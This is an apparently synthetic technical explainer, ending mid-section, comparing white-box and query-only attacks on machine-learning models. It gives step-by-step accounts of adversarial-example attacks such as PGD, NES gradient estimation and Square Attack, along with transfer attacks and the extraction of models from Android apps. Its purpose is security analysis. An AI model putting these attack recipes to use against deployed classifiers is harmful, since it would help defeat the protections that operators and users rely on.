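# How much attacker advantage white-box weight access adds over query access

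## Levels of access and how to measure an attacker's advantage

In machine-learning security, an attacker with white-box access to a model can read its architecture and all its weights. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has and how they connect. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the network performs its task. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Each input sent is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries an attacker can make before rate limits, a ban or lack of money stops the attack.

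The distinction now matters in practice because companies run many models on hardware they do not control. Outsiders can only query a photo classifier that runs on its maker's server, but if the classifier ships inside a phone app, attackers have a copy of it. This might greatly increase the risk of attack, or it might only save attackers some queries that they could have bought anyway.

Four families of attack are relevant here. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Model extraction builds an exact or approximate copy of a model from its answers. Membership inference infers whether a given record was in a model's training data. Model inversion reconstructs what a class or person in the training data looks like. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences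 for models on phones and similar devices, also covers tampering with a model and draining the device's battery.

### From labels to weights

Access to the weights most directly gives an attacker the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input or the weights changes the model's loss fastest. The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. An attacker who wants a classifier to misread a photo needs to know which pixels to darken and which to lighten, and with the weights, a single backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel.

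An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient from the model's confidence scores. In the basic method, the attacker queries the model with one input value raised by a small amount *h*, queries it again with that value lowered by *h*, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2*h*. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) points out that this takes two queries for every input value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one estimate requires 6,144 queries, and an attack takes many steps. Later methods need far fewer queries.

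Between a bare answer and the full weights lie intermediate levels:

| Level of access | What the attacker gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, label-only | The final label or text | Trial and error: the attacker learns whether an attempt worked |
| Black-box, with scores | Numerical confidences, for all labels or the likeliest few | The attacker can tell whether a failed attempt came closer, and can estimate gradients |
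| Gray-box | The architecture, some of the weights or a closely related public model | Better surrogate models |
| White-box | The architecture and all the weights | Exact gradients, internal activations, unseen tests, retraining |

A surrogate model is one that the attacker controls and uses in place of the target to prepare an attack. If the attacker then uses that attack on the target, it is called a transfer attack.

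"Gray-box" has no settled meaning. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use it for any limited view of a model's inner workings, including the probabilities from which a language model samples its words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also includes the model's written reasoning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to server logs and system prompts without any model internals. Research on attacks mostly treats scores as ordinary black-box feedback, and the table does the same. The boundary between access levels is also not strict. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that someone given word probabilities can work out architectural details such as the width of a model's hidden layers.

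Some increases in access help an attacker much more than others. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, reports that with 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with the full set of scores succeeded almost always. On a task like that, access to the weights can hardly raise the success rate above what scores already give, but it can still reduce the number of queries needed.

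### Why weights cannot make an attacker weaker

An attacker who has the weights can run the model on their own machine and query it as often as they like, so they can still use every attack that works through queries. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access permits, and those that need only queries (test sets, manual attacks, transfer attacks and gradient-free searches) remain available at every higher level.

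The argument holds only if the attacker has hardware that can run the model and the copy matches the target. A hosted service may filter its model's inputs and outputs, and an attacker testing a bare copy offline learns nothing about those filters.

Yet experiments sometimes show a black-box method beating a white-box one. Such an experiment compares two algorithms rather than two levels of access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) treats the result as a warning sign that the white-box algorithm is failing. In a typical case, the defence first passes each image through a cleaning step with no usable derivative. This stalls an attack that follows the gradient but doesn't affect one that never used gradients. An attacker with the weights can get around the problem by running the cleaning step as usual on the forward pass, then computing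 the gradient on the backward pass as if the step had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough because the cleaned image closely resembles the original. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attack. Seven depended on unusable gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, and reduced the accuracy of four of the seven defended models to zero.

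Extra information can mislead an attack algorithm in the same way at lower levels of access. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to a setting where the model returns only its top label and that label's confidence score. The adapted attack mostly performed worse than an older attack that ignores the score.

Auditors, who probe models with their owners' consent, see the same effect. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small detectors to recognise lies in a language model's replies, using different levels of access: the reply text, word probabilities, and the model's hidden layers. On one kind of lie absent from their training data, the detectors did best with the probabilities and somewhat worse when hidden layers were added, plausibly because they overfitted the training examples. In principle, more access never hurts,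 because an auditor can discard the hidden layers and recover the better score. But the auditor has to know that discarding them would help, and using the access well takes skill and testing.

For the same reason, every published success rate is a lower bound on what an attacker with that access could achieve, set by the best algorithm tried so far. The gap between a white-box rate and a black-box rate is a difference between two lower bounds, so it can grow or shrink as either method improves.

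### Three measures of advantage

*Success at an equal budget* compares attack success rates while holding the attacker's effort fixed, in queries, computing steps or hours. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated limits.

*Queries for equal success* measures how many queries an attacker needs to make up for not having the weights, at a fixed success rate. Goyal and colleagues call this kind of trade an exchange rate. In their lie-detection task, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a score of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing access. The exchange rate depends on the task and the model. These scores are averages over four language models, and on one of them, Mistral, more data could close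 the gap.

*Total cost* adds up money, computing time, labour and the expected loss from getting caught. Suya and colleagues argue that real attackers care about this measure because they want methods that work at a low total cost, but concede that total effort is harder to count than an algorithm's steps.

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A marketplace runs a classifier that blocks photos of counterfeit handbags, and a seller wants altered photos to get through. With the weights, a gradient attack of 50 steps works on 95 photos in 100. A query attack works on 4 in 100 after 50 queries and on 95 in 100 after 5,000. At an equal budget of 50, the weights look decisive because they raise the success rate from 4% to 95%. To match that 95%, the query attack needs 100 times as many queries as the gradient attack needs steps. But if a query costs a tenth of a cent, 5,000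 of them cost only $5 per photo, which is little to a seller who earns $400 from each listing. If extracting the weights from an app takes $2,000 of a specialist's time, the seller recovers that cost only after 400 photos.

Detection can reverse this even if the model and both algorithms stay the same. Suppose the marketplace closes any account after 500 near-identical uploads, and each account costs $30 to set up. The seller then needs ten accounts per photo, which raises the cost per photo from $5 to $305, and getting the weights becomes the cheaper option by the seventh photo.

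### Comparing like with like

These measures isolate the value of weight access only if the two attackers are alike in everything else. A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Suya and colleagues sorted their attacks by four parts of the threat model: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, what feedback the attacker gets, how closely the attacker's own data resemble the training data, and how much of their own data the attacker has.

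Sorting the attacks this way overturned a published result. ODS-RGF, which used four surrogate models to guide its queries, needed 1,242 queries on average, against 2,317 for Square Attack, an older method without surrogates. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could think of. They prepared an adversarial example on the surrogates, tried it on the target, and made further queries only if it failed. Square Attack's average dropped to 117 queries, and it succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%. ODS-RGF had looked about twice as efficient because it had surrogates, but when both attacks had them, Square Attack needed about a tenth as many queries.

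Stopping rules distort comparisons too. Evaluations of transfer attacks usually run every method for the same number of steps, commonly 10, or 40 when the attacker wants one specific wrong label. One method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for more steps, and it still took less time than a slower method needed for 40 steps. Easy targets also hide differences between attacks, because almost every attack on an ordinary undefended classifier approaches 100% success if it may change the image enough. Comparing success rates there would make access to the weights look worthless. When the permitted change was halved, some of the same attacks fell below 60%.

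These experiments all used image classifiers, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to language models. The faults in method, however, would undermine a comparison on any kind of model. If the white-box attacker spends much more time than the black-box attacker, we can learn little about how much the weights helped by comparing their results.

### Hosted, sealed and readable models

For the maker of a model, the choice of access level comes down to where the model runs.

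| Deployment | Can the attacker read the weights? | What limits queries? | Who can see them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted: runs on the provider's servers | No | Prices, rate limits, bans | The provider |
| Sealed on-device: runs on the user's device, with weights hidden by hardware or obfuscation | Not while the protection holds | Often only the device's speed | Often nobody but the attacker |
| Readable on-device: weights can be copied and loaded elsewhere | Yes | The attacker's own hardware | Nobody but the attacker |

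Running a model on an attacker's own machine helps the attacker even if the weights are sealed, because it allows unlimited queries. A maker may overlook this after locking the weights in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the device's owner is not meant to read. Suya and colleagues give this arrangement as their most concrete example of unlimited black-box queries. On a phone that answers 20 queries a second, an attacker can make 10,000 queries in under nine minutes, without paying for them or being monitored by a provider.

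Shipping a model to users may expose its weights, and it usually removes the limits on queries. To measure what the weights themselves add, one has to compare a shipped model whose weights the attacker can read with one whose weights are sealed. Comparing the readable model with a hosted one attributes to the weights whatever the attacker could have gained from unlimited, unmonitored queries alone. If most of an attack's gain comes from those queries, hiding the weights will do little to stop it.

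An attacker who can read a model's weights can't always compute gradients directly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues explain that many mobile frameworks, including TensorFlow Lite, compile a model into a version that can only run forwards, so the attacker must first rebuild a version that can compute gradients.

Two of the most widely used software platforms now ship language models to their users. Google's Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano to suitable computers as a file named weights.bin, which takes up about 4 GB according to Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI models*. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome chooses between variants of 2 billion and 4 billion parameters depending on the machine, and regular updates replace the whole model. Updates don't affect copies that someone has already made,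 but a copied file may be unreadable or unusable elsewhere if it is encrypted or in an undocumented format.

Apple has two current on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The larger model is stored in the device's flash storage. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) shows that any script on macOS 27 can query it with a single terminal command. Simon studied the model entirely from outside, without opening any model file, because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. A licence won't stop an attacker, who can at least query the model locally and can also get the weights if no technical protection prevents it.

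## Fooling a classifier with gradients and with queries alone

An attacker who can only query a classifier can't compute its gradients directly, but can still infer from its answers which changes to an image help fool it. Early query attacks needed millions of queries per image, while current ones often need fewer than a hundred on an undefended model. Researchers compare all of these attacks with the one that an attacker who had the weights would use.

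### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an image in many small steps. Each step pushes the model's loss up, and a correction after each step keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is in effect the strongest attack that relies only on gradients. One step is:

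*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π [ *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)) ]

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, *y* is its correct label, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value in the image. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient component is positive or negative, and α is the step size. If a colour value has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit.

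Suppose colour values run from 0 to 255, ε is 8 and α is 2. A red value that began at 100 is now 107, and its slope is positive. The step takes it to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. The attack updates every other value in the image in the same way at the same time. It uses only the sign of each slope because the limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker gains most by moving every value as far as allowed, however gentle its slope. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, moves the whole distance ε in one step and ignores how the gradient changes along the way.

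A method that only moves toward higher loss can get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is lower than at others. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, so one run did about as well as many.

### What a gradient costs in queries

A 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a standard size for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. The basic way to estimate a gradient from queries, called a central finite difference, takes two queries per value, or 301,056 queries for one gradient. An attacker with the weights gets the exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as much computing as three queries.

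Ten steps of PGD would therefore take about 3 million queries. On a phone that answers 20 queries a second, one gradient takes more than four hours and the ten steps nearly 42 hours. Querying a hosted model also costs money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a commercial image filter that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries. At that rate, a single gradient costs about $720.

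ZOO, the 2017 attack that introduced this approach for neural networks, reduced the number of queries by estimating slopes for randomly chosen input values and updating those before moving on. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that such attacks need millions of queries to make an ImageNet classifier give a specific wrong label.

Their own method, an adaptation of natural evolution strategies (NES), tests many values at once. The attacker draws a random noise pattern *u* with one number for each input value, adds a little of it to the image, then subtracts the same amount, and compares the model's probabilities *P* for the chosen label. After *n* such pairs the estimate of the gradient is:

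∇*P* ≈ (1 / 2*n*σ) · Σ *u*ᵢ [ *P*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − *P*(*x* − σ*u*ᵢ) ]

where σ sets the strength of the noise. Each bracket measures the slope along one random pattern. Patterns that raise the probability enter the sum with a plus sign and patterns that lower it with a minus sign. Averaged over many patterns, the parts unrelated to the gradient tend to cancel, while the parts that point along it add up. Fifty pairs cost 100 queries whatever the size of the image, although the estimate gets noisier as the image grows. The attacker then runs PGD with the sign of the estimate in place of the true sign.

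Ilyas and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the goal and a limit of 5% of the colour range on each value. The last column applies the $2.40 price to their medians:

| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
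| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so estimating one gradient by finite differences would take 536,406 queries, two for each color value. When Ilyas and colleagues could see the probabilities for every class, their median attack took only about 12,000 queries. They also fooled Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned scores for only a few top labels.

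### Why a search can skip the gradient

Estimating the complete gradient accurately takes 301,056 queries, but an attacker doesn't need to do that. The attacker needs only an image on the wrong side of the boundary between two labels. Suppose the loss is linear, with an equally steep slope for every input value. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount, with 55% of the changes in the right direction and 45% in the wrong one, the loss still rises by a tenth of the maximum possible. If that is enough to cross the boundary, a very poor estimate of the gradient will do.

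An attacker also has far fewer useful directions to search than an image has input values. Neighbouring pixels affect a network in similar ways, so the attacker can change them in blocks. One attack from 2026 searches for a coarse 32-by-32-pixel pattern and enlarges it to fit the photo, which cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of 49. Successful changes usually push each value to its limit, so the attacker can mostly ignore intermediate amounts and choose only whether to raise or lower each value.

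Random search exploits all of this without estimating any slope. The attacker makes a random change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the score moved the right way. The best-known version is Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed around the way image classifiers process pixels:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts every colour channel up or down by the full limit ε.
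2. Choose a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, a random direction, up or down. Shift the whole square by 2ε in that direction and clip the result to the limit, so that nearly every value ends at +ε or −ε.
3. Query the model and subtract the highest score of any wrong label from the score of the correct label. If this margin has shrunk, keep the square. Otherwise discard it.
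4. Stop when the margin falls below zero, which means that the model has the label wrong.

Each square initially covers 5% of the image's area, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. The area halves at set points, and by the 8,000th query the squares measure about 3 by 3 pixels. Squares work well because most image networks begin with small square filters that slide across the picture, and a square fully covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area.

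Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on each of three undefended ImageNet models, with a limit of 5% of the colour range and at most 10,000 queries. Any wrong label counted as success, which is an easier goal than the one Ilyas and colleagues set. SignHunter, the closest competitor on average queries, estimates only the signs of the gradient:

| Target | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
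|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| Inception v3 | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | SignHunter | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |

The averages and medians cover successful attacks only. A median of 1 on VGG-16 means that the stripes alone fooled the model in at least half of those attacks, before any search. On ResNet-50, the average attack used about one four-thousandth of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient by finite differences. The phone from the earlier example would process 73 queries in under four seconds.

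Square Attack's design accounts for much of this. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels at random and gave each its own direction, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 401. The type of limit on the change also matters. An attacker who must keep the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images small, rather than the change to each value, can no longer make large shifts across the whole image. Under this limit, Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images on Inception v3 and averaged 1,100 queries when it succeeded.

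### Gradient masking

Square Attack did better than PGD, which uses the weights, on some models. The clearest cases all involve defended models. In one test, both attacks targeted an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against changes to individual pixels, but the limit was on the Euclidean size of the overall change. With a limit of 2.5, PGD left the model correct on 69.2% of images after one run and 36.0% after 100 restarts. Square Attack, with 10,000 queries, left it correct on 2.4%.

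The explanation is gradient masking. A masked model still has adversarial examples, but its gradients no longer lead to them. For example, if the loss stays flat until a pixel has moved by 5 levels and then jumps, the gradient at the starting point is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A random search that moves the pixel by 8 levels gets past the flat part and can detect the jump by comparing the two losses. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 relied on similar effects.

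Masking also blocks query attacks that estimate gradients, because even an accurate estimate of a useless gradient doesn't help the attacker. In the same test with a limit of 2.0, the model stayed correct on 80.1% of images under Bandits, a gradient-estimating attack, and on 79.6% under one run of PGD. Under Square Attack, it stayed correct on only 16.7%.

More computation can sometimes make a gradient attack succeed despite masked gradients. Clean logit pairing, a training method that penalises differing scores, and logit squeezing, which penalises large ones, both mask gradients. On two digit classifiers defended this way, one run of PGD left accuracies of 62.4% and 70.6%, and 10,000 restarts lowered them to 4.1% and 5.0%. A single run of Square Attack lowered them to 6.1% and 2.6%. Evidently, not all models have the loss peaks of similar height that Mądry and colleagues saw on their own.

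Square Attack's one record on a well-tested robust model was on TRADES, another hardened digit classifier. It cut accuracy to 92.58%, slightly below the 93.33% reached by the best white-box attack at the time. This took 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image.

An attacker who has the weights can also run Square Attack to get around gradient masking, and evaluators now do this routinely. AutoAttack, the standard test of robust classifiers, combines several gradient attacks with Square Attack.

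### When the model returns only a label

A small change to an image almost never changes the label, so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether the change helped. Label-only attacks therefore start with an image that the model already labels differently from the original, such as a photo of something else, and move it closer to the original while keeping the labels different.

Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, uses a random walk. Each step moves the image a little sideways and a little towards the original, and the attacker keeps the step if the model still gets the image wrong. According to *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark of classifier robustness, the attack took on the order of a million queries for one image.

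HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in 2019, wastes fewer queries. The attacker first runs a binary search between the original and the misclassified image to find a point on the boundary. Each query halves the remaining distance, so ten queries locate the point to within a thousandth of the starting gap. Near the boundary, a small random nudge changes the label about half the time. The attacker adds up the nudges that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that gave the correct one to estimate the direction that leads most directly away from the correct label. This is the NES estimate with a yes or no in place of a measured slope. The attacker steps in that direction, searches back towards the original to reach a closer point on the boundary, and repeats.

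Ilyas and colleagues used a different method in their 2.7-million-query attack. They added random noise to the image many times, checked the classifier's output for the target label each time, and combined the results into a score for NES to use. Each score requires a batch of queries, which explains much of the 234-fold gap between this attack and the one that had access to all the probabilities.

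*RoBIC* reports that later methods reduced the number of queries from a million to tens of thousands, then thousands, and finally fewer than 1,000 on ImageNet for two attacks, SurFree and RayS. These counts are for finding an image with low distortion. According to Suya and colleagues, attacks that estimate gradients do better at that task, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better when the size of the change has a fixed limit.

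Scores still help an attacker a great deal. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence that distorts scores, reports that the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands. A company that stops returning scores can therefore expect attackers to need perhaps a hundred times as many queries. That could matter on a hosted model, especially if the provider watches for long runs of similar queries, but it would matter little on a sealed device, where thousands of queries take only minutes.

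### What theory guarantees

A better attack can lower the measured query count, so a defender would like a lower bound that holds for every attack. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) sought such a bound in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. They treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale, on which an attacker with unlimited queries eventually knows the model's output for every input. They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker, with 99% probability, cause errors on at least half as large a share of inputs as the best possible white-box attacker could.

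The attacker in this definition has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the distribution of the data and the training method. Only the training examples are secret. Each query returns one of two labels.

The lower bound follows from counting. After *q* yes-or-no answers, the attacker can be in at most 2^*q* different situations, and so can choose among at most 2^*q* attack plans. Let *s* be the largest share of possible trained models on which any one fixed plan works. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs 2^*q* × *s* to be at least 1 − κ, which gives:

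*q* ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / *s*)

As the boundary that training produces becomes less predictable, *s* shrinks and the attacker needs more queries. But the guarantee is weak because the bound grows only logarithmically as *s* shrinks. If every fixed plan fails on all but one in a million possible models, the bound for 99% success is only 20 queries. The bound also assumes that each answer gives the attacker one bit, so there is no comparable guarantee for a model that returns detailed scores.

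The number of queries an attacker needs varies widely between learning methods. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. On a simple two-dimensional task, Głuch and Urbanke proved that the number of queries needed to do nearly as much damage as a white-box attacker grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, because the classifier's behaviour in one region reveals little about its behaviour in the next. If a straight line separates the classes instead, the attacker can locate two points on it by binary search, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

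The closest they come to a neural network is a small quadratic one that separates two concentric spheres in *d* dimensions. Its boundary is an ellipsoid described by about *d*² numbers, so they expect roughly *d*² queries to be enough for an attack. They proved a lower bound on queries proportional to *d* for a simplified version of the network's errors, and they conjecture that it also holds for the real network.

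Another theorem links security to accuracy for learning methods that are about equally unlikely to err at any given point. If a model has a 1% error rate and a white-box attacker could fool it on half of all inputs, the theorem guarantees that an attacker with only query access would need at least about 5 queries to do the same. With an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, the guarantee would rise to about 64. Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any classifier, but the size of change it protects against is inversely proportional to the square root of the input's dimension. On a 224×224 colour image, ignoring constant factors, a guarantee of 1,000 queries would cover only changes about 388,000 times smaller than the gap between classes.

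*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) shows that if an attacker can succeed with few queries, a learner can become robust from few training examples. It follows that attackers need many queries on any task where robust learning needs enormous amounts of data. This gives some reassurance to a defender whose attackers have a limited query budget, but it doesn't help one who has released the weights.

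Optimisation theory gives upper bounds on how many queries are enough. A random direction in *d* dimensions captures on average 1/*d* of the squared length of the gradient. In line with this, Nesterov and Spokoiny showed in 2017 that methods that follow random directions usually need at most about *d* times as many steps as methods that follow the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved a similar result for a variant of Square Attack, where the bound on the number of steps also grows in proportion to *d* if the squares always cover the same share of the image. Their proof assumes a smooth loss and no limit on the size of the change, and it guarantees only that the search will reach a nearly flat point, which may not be an adversarial example.

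Square Attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50, far below the factor of 150,528. The bounds must cover the hardest loss surfaces, whereas an undefended classifier has a decision boundary close to almost every image and many ways to cross it. No proof rules out low-query attacks on the networks that companies deploy.

### Recent measurements

On undefended models, query counts have fallen little since Square Attack. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, introduced RIBA, which spends local computing to save queries. After every query it trains a small network to predict how well a given change would work, then uses those predictions to choose the next change. They compared it with Square Attack on a classifier of 32-pixel images from the CIFAR-10 collection and on two ImageNet models:

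| Target | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

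Neither attack is best in every setting. Square Attack's stripes suit networks built from sliding filters but work less well on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a set of patches. RIBA does better on difficult images. On Inception v3, it needed a median of 1,484 queries for the 5% of images hardest for it, while Square Attack needed 2,442 for its own hardest 5%. RIBA can also send queries in batches, which helps when each call to a service is slow. On CIFAR-10, batches of 8 cut the average number of calls from 107 to 24 but increased the total number of queries.

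*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and found that the best ones now use information from a surrogate model, whether the attacker sees scores or only labels. It also found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries to attack with any method, and that networks with smoother boundaries, including ViT-B/16, resist query attacks better than ResNet-50.

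Adversarial training changes the comparison. The defender runs an attack such as PGD during training and teaches the model to label the altered images correctly, which moves the boundary further from most images. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested attacks on ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They used 5,000 images and limited each change to 4 of 255 levels, about a third of what the earlier ImageNet tests allowed. The table gives success rates for AutoAttack, which has the weights, Square Attack, which sees scores, and SignFlip, which sees only labels:

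| Adversarially trained target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% |

Weight access multiplies the success rate by 2.5 to 3 here, and the ratio is largest on the most robust model. Since AutoAttack includes Square Attack, the 28-point gap on ResNet-50 is a fair measure of what gradients add to random search. Square Attack succeeded 79% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50. Doubling the query budget did not change the pattern.

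Krone and colleagues got a different result on CIFAR-10 when they attacked one of the most robust models on RobustBench with a limit of 8 levels. RIBA succeeded on 18% of images, the same as PGD with up to 10,000 steps, and FGSM succeeded on 13%. RIBA's successful attacks took a median of 414 queries, eight times as many as on the undefended model. The test used only 100 images, so it could easily have missed a difference of several points, and PGD alone is a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

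Image size probably also explains part of the disagreement. A robust model has fewer adversarial examples and they are harder to find, so the attacker needs a more accurate gradient estimate, and the number of queries this takes starts to matter again. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, 10,000 queries are more than enough to compute a complete finite-difference gradient, but for a 224-pixel image they cover only a thirtieth of it.

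## Attacks through substitute models and models taken from apps

An attacker who can't get gradients from the target can run PGD or a similar method on a surrogate model. The attacker prepares this transfer attack entirely offline, so the target may receive only one query, the attack itself. A provider that watches for long runs of similar queries would see nothing unusual.

The surrogate can be a public model built for a similar task, a model trained to imitate the target's outputs, or an approximate copy rebuilt from measurements of a device's power use. Training an imitation takes queries, but the attacker only has to make them once and can then attack any number of images.

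### Why attacks transfer and why they fail

Models trained for similar tasks tend to rely on similar features, so a change that misleads one often misleads another. How well this works depends on how closely their gradients agree. Suppose the attacker moves an image a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If *g* is the target's gradient, ‖*g*‖ its length and θ the angle between the two gradients, the target's loss rises by about:

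ε · ‖*g*‖ · cos θ

An attacker who has the target's own gradient gets cos θ = 1. With a surrogate for which cos θ is 0.1, the attacker needs a change ten times as large for the same effect. Two random directions in a 224-by-224 colour image are almost at right angles, with a cosine typically about 1/388 in magnitude, so a surrogate unrelated to the target helps little more than random noise. The formula holds only for small changes, but it explains why an attacker with a poor surrogate has to alter the image more visibly.

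Transfer is even harder when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. If any wrong label counts as success, the attacker can use any route out of the correct label's region. To reach a chosen label, the attacker needs the surrogate's region for that label to lie in roughly the same direction as the target model's.

Mobile apps are a good source of close surrogates because developers often fine-tune a public model, retraining only part of it for their own task. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, extracted 267 TensorFlow Lite models from 62,822 Android apps. Of these, 182 were identical copies of models from a Google vision toolkit, and 43 of the other 85 shared more than 80% of their structure with a model on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public repository.

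Huang and colleagues picked ten of the fine-tuned models and used the public parent of each as a surrogate. They ran 11 attacks on ten images per model and counted an attack as successful only if two researchers couldn't see that the image had changed. The attacks succeeded 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% when the surrogate was a randomly chosen public model. The success rate rose with the similarity between parent and target, with a correlation of 0.93. The attacks succeeded 45% and 57% of the time on the two models that were more than 96% similar to their parents, and between 4% and 26% of the time on the six that were less than 50% similar. The test was very small, but the pattern matches the formula's prediction.

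A year later, Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, built better surrogates from the same public parent models. They compared the app's weights with the parent's to see which layers the developer had retrained, and used the app's list of labels to decide which images to collect. They then fine-tuned the parent in the same way to separate the class they wanted to attack from one other class. In laboratory tests with 50 images each, attacks built on the parent alone had success rates of 4% to 34%, and attacks built on the new surrogates had rates of 12% to 78%. On three real apps, the new attack fooled a skin-cancer classifier on 94% of images, a traffic-sign reader on 76% and a banknote reader on 56%. The paper's headline rate of 71.7% is the share of apps on which the attack worked (38 of 53), not the share of images it fooled.

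These are gray-box attacks, even though the attackers had a file containing all the weights. They couldn't compute gradients on the TensorFlow Lite file, so they used the weights to find and adapt a surrogate model and computed gradients on that.

### Recovering gradients from an app's model

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) removed this obstacle with a tool called REOM, described in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*. They searched 173,905 Android apps, found TensorFlow Lite code in 674 of them and extracted 244 models. REOM translates a model into ONNX, an open format for exchanging models, and then into PyTorch, a framework that can compute gradients. It converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%), while existing converters could convert only 16 (6.6%).

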